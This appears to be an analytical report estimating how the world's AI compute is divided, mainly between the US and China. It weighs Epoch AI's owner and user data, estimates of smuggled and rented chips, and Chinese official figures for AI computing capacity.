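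Epoch AI treats Chinese buyers as one group. It assigns them the chips that Nvidia and AMD adapted to comply with US export rules, some of the A100s sold before those rules began, and all of Huawei's output, assuming that Huawei sold everything it made. The total leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now tracks separately, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch AI has since added to its sales data.

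Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, a share that was falling. Google alone owned around 5 million H100 equivalents. Its TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

The hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of the rise may come from gaps in the early data, because the sales figures include Google's chips only from 2023 and Amazon's only from 2024. The hyperscalers therefore probably owned a little more in early 2024 than the dataset shows.

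China's entire 5% share of 20 million H100e is about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's correction to its figures for one type of Amazon chip was about 70% as large.

### What the owner figures imply for countries

Other American owners include CoreWeave, with about 4% of the world's compute, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with almost 3%, and Tesla, with about 0.6%. Together with the five hyperscalers, they bring the American owner share to roughly 79%. Chinese owners hold 5%, and the dataset doesn't give the nationality of those who own the remaining 16% or so. The American owner share could therefore be from 79% to almost 95%.

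Nvidia's accounts help estimate the missing part. The company says that 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", a marketing label for projects meant to give other countries their own AI capacity. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of demand. Since Nvidia supplies over 60% of AI compute, these projects might account for about 9% of the world's new compute that year, which would put the American owner share at around 85%. This estimate is crude because it treats a share of one year's revenue as a share of the whole stock, and some foreign buyers surely fall outside Nvidia's label.

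Epoch AI calculates the intervals with Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws a possible value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Each interval covers the middle 90% of the results. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, Microsoft and Meta would probably both own more, and Microsoft would still be ahead.

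Shared errors cancel out less when comparing countries. An error in Nvidia's total shifts the estimates for most American owners together but doesn't affect Huawei's total, and over the past year Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated AI compute. An error in estimating Huawei's production therefore carries over almost entirely into the estimated compute gap between the United States and China.

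Owner shares do not show where the chips are, either. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, while most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched another dataset that uses customs records of AI chip imports to estimate national shares.

### Sold, running and retired

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e of compute, but not all of it was running. A chip may go first to a company that assembles servers, then to a data centre, and then wait for power and cabling. Nvidia can record the revenue when the chip goes to the server company. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by the end of the year it was putting some chips into service within weeks.

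Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute was running at the end of 2025 from earlier chip sales. If chips take one quarter to install, the total is everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e, which Epoch AI uses as its reference figure. If they take two quarters, the total is about 12 million. Neither total includes Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

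The delay can also change the compute gap, because a country that is growing faster has a larger share of its chips waiting to be installed. Suppose one country's purchases triple its stock every year and another's double it, and both take three months to install a chip. The first has about 76% of its chips running and the second about 84%. If the first has bought 10 times as many chips as the second, it has only 9 times as many running. If installation takes six months, it has 8.2 times as many running. Cottier and Bye assumed a four-month delay for Huawei's chips, so Chinese installation times may not be very different from American ones, but no one has measured them across either country.

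Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its counts. Specialists disagree about how long AI chips last, and Epoch AI considers three to six years likely. The omission hardly matters while growth is this fast. If the stock triples every year, the stock of three years ago is one twenty-seventh of today's, so removing all chips at least three years old would reduce the total by less than 4%. If the stock only doubled every year, removing them would reduce it by 12.5%. Ignoring retirement therefore overstates the shares of countries whose stocks grow slowly, because a larger fraction of their chips is old.

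Annual totals also go out of date quickly. New capacity per quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with 2 million H100e of compute, about twice what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count.

### Who uses the chips

Ownership is a poor guide to which developers have compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference.

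| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip numbers from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but not which chips the data centres held. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, weighted by how much power each chip model uses. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer adds 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers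 of H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and A100s, at 1,000 watts each. The H100s would take 60 MW and the A100s 40 MW, or 40,000 chips of each kind. An estimate based on media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a broadly similar total.

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for a different reason. Epoch AI knows fairly well how much compute Google and Meta own, but not how they divide it among AI research, the systems that choose adverts and posts, and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

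The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. These figures can't show each country's share of chip use, because the dataset doesn't yet include any Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that leading Chinese developers would qualify in principle, and that it focuses on American developers largely because Epoch's analysts know the American industry best.

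User figures can also change without anyone buying or moving a chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor SpaceXAI. Both companies are American, so the deal did not change national shares. The same lease to a Chinese developer would have raised China's user share by more than a percentage point, measured against the end-2025 total, without changing China's host or owner shares.

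### Ratios by host and by user

Pilz and Khan (2026) compare the two countries under both rules in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a study for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They project that at the end of 2026 the United States will host about 11 times as much AI compute as China, but that American companies will use only 8.1 times as much as Chinese companies.

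The difference between those ratios suggests roughly how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If American companies use about as much compute as the United States hosts, Chinese companies use about 36% more than China hosts, since 11 divided by 8.1 is 1.36. The true figure would be higher if American companies use more compute than the United States hosts, and lower if they use less.

Pilz and Khan also compare the five largest developers in each country. The American developers lead by 10 to 1 in arithmetic speed (80% interval: 6 to 18) and by 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth. Since bandwidth often limits inference, Chinese developers are probably closer to their American competitors in running models than in training them. One likely reason for the smaller bandwidth gap is the H20, which is far slower than an H100 at arithmetic but has slightly faster memory.

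The interval for arithmetic speed is wide, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. China could probably catch up considerably sooner if the American lead were 6 to 1 than if it were 18 to 1.

Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, so they have a stake in how people read the numbers. That stake could push their estimates either way, because a large lead suggests that the existing controls are working, while a small one makes stricter controls look more urgent.

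Other estimates are roughly similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a compute advantage of about 9 to 1. Epoch AI's owner figures for the end of 2025 imply about 16 to 1, even counting only the identified American owners. Some of the difference comes from the date and the counting rule, and some arises because Epoch AI's Chinese total omits smuggled and Cambricon chips.

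### From a ratio to world shares

A compute gap of 11 to 1 doesn't mean that the United States has eleven-twelfths of the world's compute. That would be true only if no other country had any. If $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and $w$ is the share held by the rest of the world, then

$$\text{US share} = (1-w)\,\frac{R}{R+1} \qquad\qquad \text{Chinese share} = \frac{1-w}{R+1}$$

The table applies this to Pilz and Khan's two national ratios, with three possible values for the rest of the world.

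| Rest of world | US and China by host (11 to 1) | US and China by user (8.1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.5% and 7.5% | 80.1% and 9.9% |
| 20% | 73.3% and 6.7% | 71.2% and 8.8% |
| 30% | 64.2% and 5.8% | 62.3% and 7.7% |

The American share depends far more on the rest of the world's share than on the American-to-Chinese ratio. Changing the ratio from 11 to 8.1 lowers the American share by about 2 percentage points, while raising the rest of the world's share from 10% to 30% lowers it by about 18. If everyone else held 20%, increasing the ratio from 6 to 18 would raise the American share only from 69% to 76% and lower China's from 11% to 4%.

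The estimate for the rest of the world has to use the same counting rule as the ratio. American companies own many data centres abroad, so combining a ratio that counts chips by host country with an estimate that counts them by owner would give shares that fit neither rule.

Converting shares to a ratio magnifies any error in the smaller share. On Epoch AI's end-2025 figures, the identified American owners hold about 79% of the world's compute and China about 5%. The world total already includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone, and the dataset mostly counts them under owners whose nationality it doesn't give. If another million H100e turned out to be in China, the American share would stay at 79%, but the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from about 16 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

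## Estimates of smuggled and rented compute

Researchers estimate smuggled and rented compute from indirect evidence, such as indictments, online adverts for banned chips, customs records and press reports of rental contracts. Nvidia's sales records don't show which chips were later smuggled into China or which ones Chinese companies are renting in Malaysia, and satellite photographs don't identify a data centre's customers. The amounts are uncertain, but they are large enough to double or nearly triple China's share of world AI compute.

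### Smuggling cases

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the smuggling allegations that prosecutors and journalists made public in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

Two cases account for almost 90% of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers (around 141,000 H100e) to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips (111,000 H100e) than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

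Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, much smuggling presumably goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's estimate adjusts for both:

$$\text{compute smuggled} = \frac{\text{compute in known cases} \times \text{fraction that reached China}}{\text{fraction of smuggling detected}}$$

The analysts assumed that 50% to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. They cut the total by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reporting and assumed that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling. The midpoints of these ranges give about 153,000 H100e in known cases, and dividing by 25% gives a total of about 610,000. Epoch AI's full calculation has a median of 530,000.

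Almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Using those two values in the same rough calculation gives 1.5 million and 190,000 H100e, close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the analysts drew on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They set the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for multiplying the known cases by four.

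The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind Epoch AI's ownership figures. One run might draw a detection rate of 40% and 10,000 Megaspeed chips reaching China, and the next might draw 15% and 45,000 chips. The analysts choose the ranges for these values, so the interval depends on their assumptions, which the simulation can't test.

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and it allowed for chips that bypass dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

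The analysts averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the one based on smuggling cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the dealer-based figure, even though that figure has less weight, because both sets include some very high values, and a high value in either set raises the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

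Evidence published since April 2026 could lower or raise these estimates. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, without giving a number, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Leaving Megaspeed out of the rough sum above would reduce it from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000. But Grunewald also cites an allegation that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, which is more than the total on Epoch AI's list. It isn't clear how many of those chips, if any, are part of the Megaspeed case.

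The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that equipment at a Chinese data centre included a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. The rack is good evidence that recent chips reach China, but it does little to show how many.

In Epoch AI's method, a fixed detection rate of 25% means that each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimate. But a run of discoveries could also mean that investigators have become better at finding smugglers, in which case the multiplier should fall.

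### The earlier CNAS estimate

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covered smuggling through shell companies that re-export small orders and through front companies that set up as cloud providers, buy chips in bulk and re-export some of them.

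The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, well within the CNAS range. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about dealers and their sales from the CNAS model. The two estimates also assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI counts about a third of the CNAS chips as older A100s, which reduces the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e, compared with 159,000 H100e for Epoch AI's estimate.

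### Why gigawatts are hard to compare with H100e

In late 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure in a different unit. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million GPUs", or one kilowatt per chip. That many chips would amount to 1.5 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 3.75 million if they were all B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each.

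Converting power directly to H100e depends on chip efficiency and on how much of the surrounding equipment the power figure includes. The table applies four possible conversion rates to 1.5 GW.

| Basis for the conversion | H100e per MW | 1.5 GW in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1,500 watts each | 670 | 1.0 million |
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2025 | 920 | 1.4 million |
| Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 1.8 million |
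| World average, January 2026 | up to 1,500 | up to 2.25 million |

The world average comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100e need over 10 GW, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This average seems too high in compute per gigawatt, because the world's mix of old and new chips is unlikely to be more efficient than Colossus 2. The 10 GW therefore probably leaves out some of the power that the other figures include. Nanos and colleagues don't specify whether their 1.5 GW covers only the chips or the whole data centre, so any of these rates could be the right one.

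All four results are above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, but the estimates cover different periods. Epoch AI's ends in December 2025, while the SemiAnalysis figure dates from almost a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If the annual amount doubled in 2026, the cumulative total would reach about 1.6 million and the two estimates would be compatible.

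Most of the evidence for the 1.5 GW is private, but Nanos and colleagues also cite public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. The main reason is that China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

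Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at at least $11 billion or so in 2026. If all of that money went on AI servers with the same ratio of compute to price as in the Supermicro case, it would buy about 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all earlier years combined.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar gap for 2024 and 2025: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS, a research organisation that traces illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the true volume (C4ADS, 2026).

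Chinese companies would have had little trouble finding room for 1.5 GW of smuggled chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates the capacity of all Chinese data centres at over 24 GW, though it notes that published estimates differ 15-fold.

### Rented compute

When researchers made the estimates below, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions a later US rule on remote access. Legal rentals don't lead to indictments that researchers could use as evidence, and cloud providers don't publish lists of their customers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US agency that enforces export controls was only beginning to list the countries where Chinese firms rent chips.

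A few contracts have become public. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100 equivalents (H100e), so about 27 deals of that size would provide a million H100e.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower bounds on how much compute Chinese companies rent. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million. Removing the compute that American frontier developers use left about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduced it to 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this bound only if they rented every chip on the rental market. Her lower bound, 670,000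 H100e, is based on reported rentals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's compute at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria used tender documents and press reports to estimate a range of sizes for each known or suspected cluster, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported clusters. The largest uncertainty is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

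A later estimate from the Institute for Progress, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), also puts rented compute at 1 million H100e, but for 2026. These figures are fairly close, but they rely on many of the same news reports and so could share the same gaps.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but training mostly involves communication between chips at the same site, and the developer can download the finished weights at the end. Industry insiders told the Chinese business magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them for users at home. Rented chips may therefore matter more for training than their share of China's compute suggests.

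### China's total from the supply side

Zakaria calculated China's total compute by adding rented compute to each of three estimates of the chips inside the country. The last column of the table shows each figure as a share of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
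|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 2.3% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 4.5% |
| **All chips in China** | **1,816,000** | **1.1–3.0 million** | **9.1%** |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 5.1% |
| **Total available** | **2,842,000** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **14.2%** |

Nearly half of the legal imports are H20s, about 1.5 million chips that count as 224,000 H100e. This conversion understates how useful they are for running models, because the H20's memory is fast relative to its processing speed. The import figure leaves out the H200s that the US began to allow into China in December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of them had arrived by November 2026.

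Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in Chinese-designed chips. Nine smaller designers supply the rest, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 70,500. Zakaria considers these counts more reliable than those for smuggling and rental, though it is less certain that the chips perform as their makers claim.

The smuggling figure combines the CNAS estimate for 2024 with a new simulation for 2025. Zakaria counted all 140,000 of the CNAS chips as H100 equivalents. Using Epoch AI's conversion, which adjusts for the older A100s, would lower his smuggling total from 452,000 to about 415,000. News of the Supermicro indictment had a larger effect, raising his median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

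The ends of Zakaria's overall range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. That would be a true 90% range only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If their errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The true range is probably in between, because strong Chinese demand would increase both smuggling and rental, but a company that can rent the chips it needs has less reason to smuggle them.

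### China's total from the demand side

Nick Corvino's companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates China's compute from how Chinese companies use their chips. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services use the equivalent of 237,000 H100s (H100e) running continuously. Serving 300 million occasional users, who each send a few short queries a day, takes only about 1,000 H100e of that total, while serving business customers takes about 50,000.

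Chips that serve users sit idle some of the time, because demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumed they are busy 55% of the time, so the services would require about 431,000 H100e.

He estimated training compute separately, starting from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised this by half to allow for likely underreporting, then scaled it up to cover the training runs and experiments of about 20 organisations, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training requires about 128,000 H100e. Services and training together need about 558,000 H100e.

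The last step multiplies that number by five. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs:

$$\frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million H100e}$$

The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino took the 10–30% range from conversations with experts and other people's estimates.

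This step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. On average, 237,000 H100e are running services and 43,000, about a third of the training chips, are training models. Dividing the total of 280,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's result.

### How much the agreement proves

Zakaria and Corvino did not compare numbers until both had finished, so neither could have adjusted his answer to match the other's. Zakaria thought the agreement suggested their estimates might be about right, but Corvino wrote that they could both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

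Corvino is right to be cautious, because his method could easily have produced a very different number. His estimate is within 10% of Zakaria's total only if the utilisation rate is between about 18% and 22%. That interval is a fifth of the range he considered plausible, so a match this close had roughly a one-in-five chance even if the supply estimate was wrong. Correcting for the double-counted idle time would remove the match.

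The two totals may also measure different things. Zakaria's 2.8 million includes rented chips, whereas Corvino describes his 20% as the working share of chips that China has purchased. If Corvino's total covers only purchased chips, it should be compared with Zakaria's 1.8 million H100e inside China, and the two estimates differ by more than half.

The demand estimate is more useful as a lower limit. If Corvino's workloads are about right, China can't have much less than 558,000 H100e. But legal imports and Huawei's chips already come to about 1.16 million, so that limit rules out very little.

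### From Chinese compute to a world share

Epoch AI's owner ledger gives China just over 5% of world compute, and Zakaria's count in ChinaTalk gives 5.8% for legal imports and Huawei's chips. The two sources broadly agree on the chips they both cover, which is expected because Zakaria took his figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei largely from Epoch AI. In his count, chips from nine smaller Chinese designers add 1 percentage point and smuggled chips add 2.3, which brings the share inside China to about 9%. Rentals raise China's total to 14%.

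Adding the low ends and the high ends of Zakaria's ranges separately puts China's share of the world's compute at 6–15% inside its borders and 9–24% including rentals. If the errors were unrelated, those ranges would narrow to about 7–14% and 11–20%. These percentages assume a world total of exactly 20 million. The central estimate with rentals would be 15.8% if the total were 18 million and 12.9% if it were 22 million.

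China's total and the world total also cover different chips. Epoch AI's owner ledger covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so the world total of 20 million H100e omits about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers that Zakaria included in China's total. Adding them to the world total lowers China's share with rentals only from 14.2% to 14.1%. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips need no correction because Nvidia's sales already include them.

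Timing could matter more, because the world total stops at the end of 2025, while the rental estimate includes large clusters that may not all have been running by then. The world's stock was tripling every year, or growing about 32% a quarter. If the rented chips came into use one quarter after the end of 2025, they would make up 3.9% of the compute that existed by then instead of 5.1%.

The denominator must also count chips on the same basis as the numerator. Zakaria's total for China includes every chip sold, whether or not it had been installed. Dividing that total by the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were running would give China a share of almost 18%, but this would compare all of China's chips with only the installed chips of everyone else.

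These additions change the compute gap more than they change China's share. When chips are counted by owner, including smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers reduces the American lead from about 16 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Zakaria's range for chips inside China puts the lead between 14 to 1 and 5 to 1. Counting rented chips by user would narrow the gap further.

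## Figures published by governments and officials

Chinese and US officials quote shares of world computing power that differ greatly from independent estimates. On 12 September 2026, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in Langfang that China has 21% of the world's computing power and the United States 46%. He added that China could reach 30% by 2030 under the plan for its national computing network, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2030年中国算力有望占到全球30%* (2026). Earlier that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Dallas that the American share would rise from 50% in 2025 to 80% by 2028. Asked about China, he said it would have 15%, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

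If both men mean the same thing by computing power, their forecasts can both be correct only if the American share falls from 80% to 70% or less between 2028 and 2030.

### China's official count

Chinese statistics divide computing capacity into three main kinds. General capacity comes from ordinary servers, supercomputing capacity from large scientific machines, and intelligent capacity from chips that train and run AI models. Intelligent capacity is the closest match to AI compute.

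The best-known figure for China's AI computing capacity is 1,590 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, where one exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced it at a press conference in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). In June the National Data Administration repeated the figure in its annual report on digital development. The report adds that the figure is for 16-bit precision, according to Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026).

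The precision determines how many chips the figure represents. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, so

$$\frac{1{,}590 \times 10^{18}}{989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100s at 16 bits}$$

$$\frac{1{,}590 \times 10^{18}}{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.8 \text{ million H100s at 8 bits}$$

The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. The 8-bit result would fall below that estimate's lower bound of 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's estimate did not use the ministry's number, so the match is decent evidence that the official figure is roughly right and refers to 16-bit computation.

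This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Zakaria's count of legal imports and Chinese-designed chips comes to 1.36 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips, and nobody outside the government knows whether owners of smuggled chips report them. He also counted every chip sold, while an official count of capacity presumably leaves out chips that haven't been installed. A total of 1.6 million H100s would be about 8% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then. The official figure appears to follow the host rule, so it would leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

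The quarterly changes in China's official figures for AI computing capacity are harder to believe than the level. The official figure was 788 exaFLOP/s in June 2025 (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), 1,882 in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*) and 2,592 in September 2026 (王, 2026, *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势*). Annual growth rates imply figures for September 2025 and June 2026. Growth was 146% in the year to September 2026, according to the speech that gave the 2,592 figure, and 177% in the year to June 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, Global Times).

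| End of | Intelligent capacity (exaFLOP/s) | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,183 (implied) | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% |

In the last quarter of 2025, China supposedly added 536 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 540,000 H100s. That is more than the full-year output of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which You and colleagues put at 460,000 H100 equivalents. IDC had projected only 1,037 exaFLOP/s for the end of the year. Many large sites may have opened at once, but the count may also have begun to include more existing capacity. The industry ministry's monitoring platform covered ten provincial-level regions in August 2025 and the whole country a year later, according to *建设算力调度平台，就像提供一个“美团”* (张, 2026).

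Since December, China's official figures for its AI compute have grown at a rate that would not quite double them in a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. If the world's stock is still growing at close to that rate, China's figures imply that its share is falling.

### The national computing network

Wu's forecast refers to Eastern Data, Western Compute, a network that China launched in February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres, many of them in western provinces with cool weather and plentiful renewable power, that process data from the crowded east. A chip architect quoted by 张 explained that the western sites suit training and other jobs that can wait, because requests from Beijing or Shenzhen can take more than 50 milliseconds to reach them, which is too slow for some services.

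The eight hubs held 80% of China's intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025), but they don't operate as a single system. The data administration's platform could monitor 857 exaFLOP/s of computing resources, at most 54% of the official intelligent computing total, and could assign jobs to only 96 exaFLOP/s. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a later figure of 110 exaFLOP/s available for scheduling, or 7% of the total.

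Wu compared the planned platform to Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery app. Customers would be able to see which data centres have spare capacity, how good they are and what they charge. But he said that even once the app is built, somebody still has to sign up the restaurants.

Much of the capacity also sits idle. Che (2024) reported in *Tech war* fears of a glut, made worse by mismatches between GPUs and the work that customers wanted to run. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, acknowledged in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and singled out those led by local governments. The official total measures China's installed capacity, and the government could not simply redirect all of it to one project.

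### What Wu's 21% can mean

Wu spoke of computing power in general, and the reports of his speech give no numerical precision, counting rule or source for the current shares. Official Chinese figures imply that 21% is too high to be China's share of AI compute. At 16-bit precision, September's 2,592 exaFLOP/s equals 2.6 million H100s. For that to be 21% of the world's AI compute, the world total would have to be about 12.5 million H100 equivalents, but chip designers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025 and many more since.

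Wu was most likely including ordinary servers, which China has in large numbers. Chinese institutions have compared countries this way before. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* estimates general capacity from servers, not personal computers or phones, and uses the totals to compare countries. Che reported in 2024 that China had 26% of the world's total computing power. If Wu's number comes from the same series, China's share fell five percentage points in two years.

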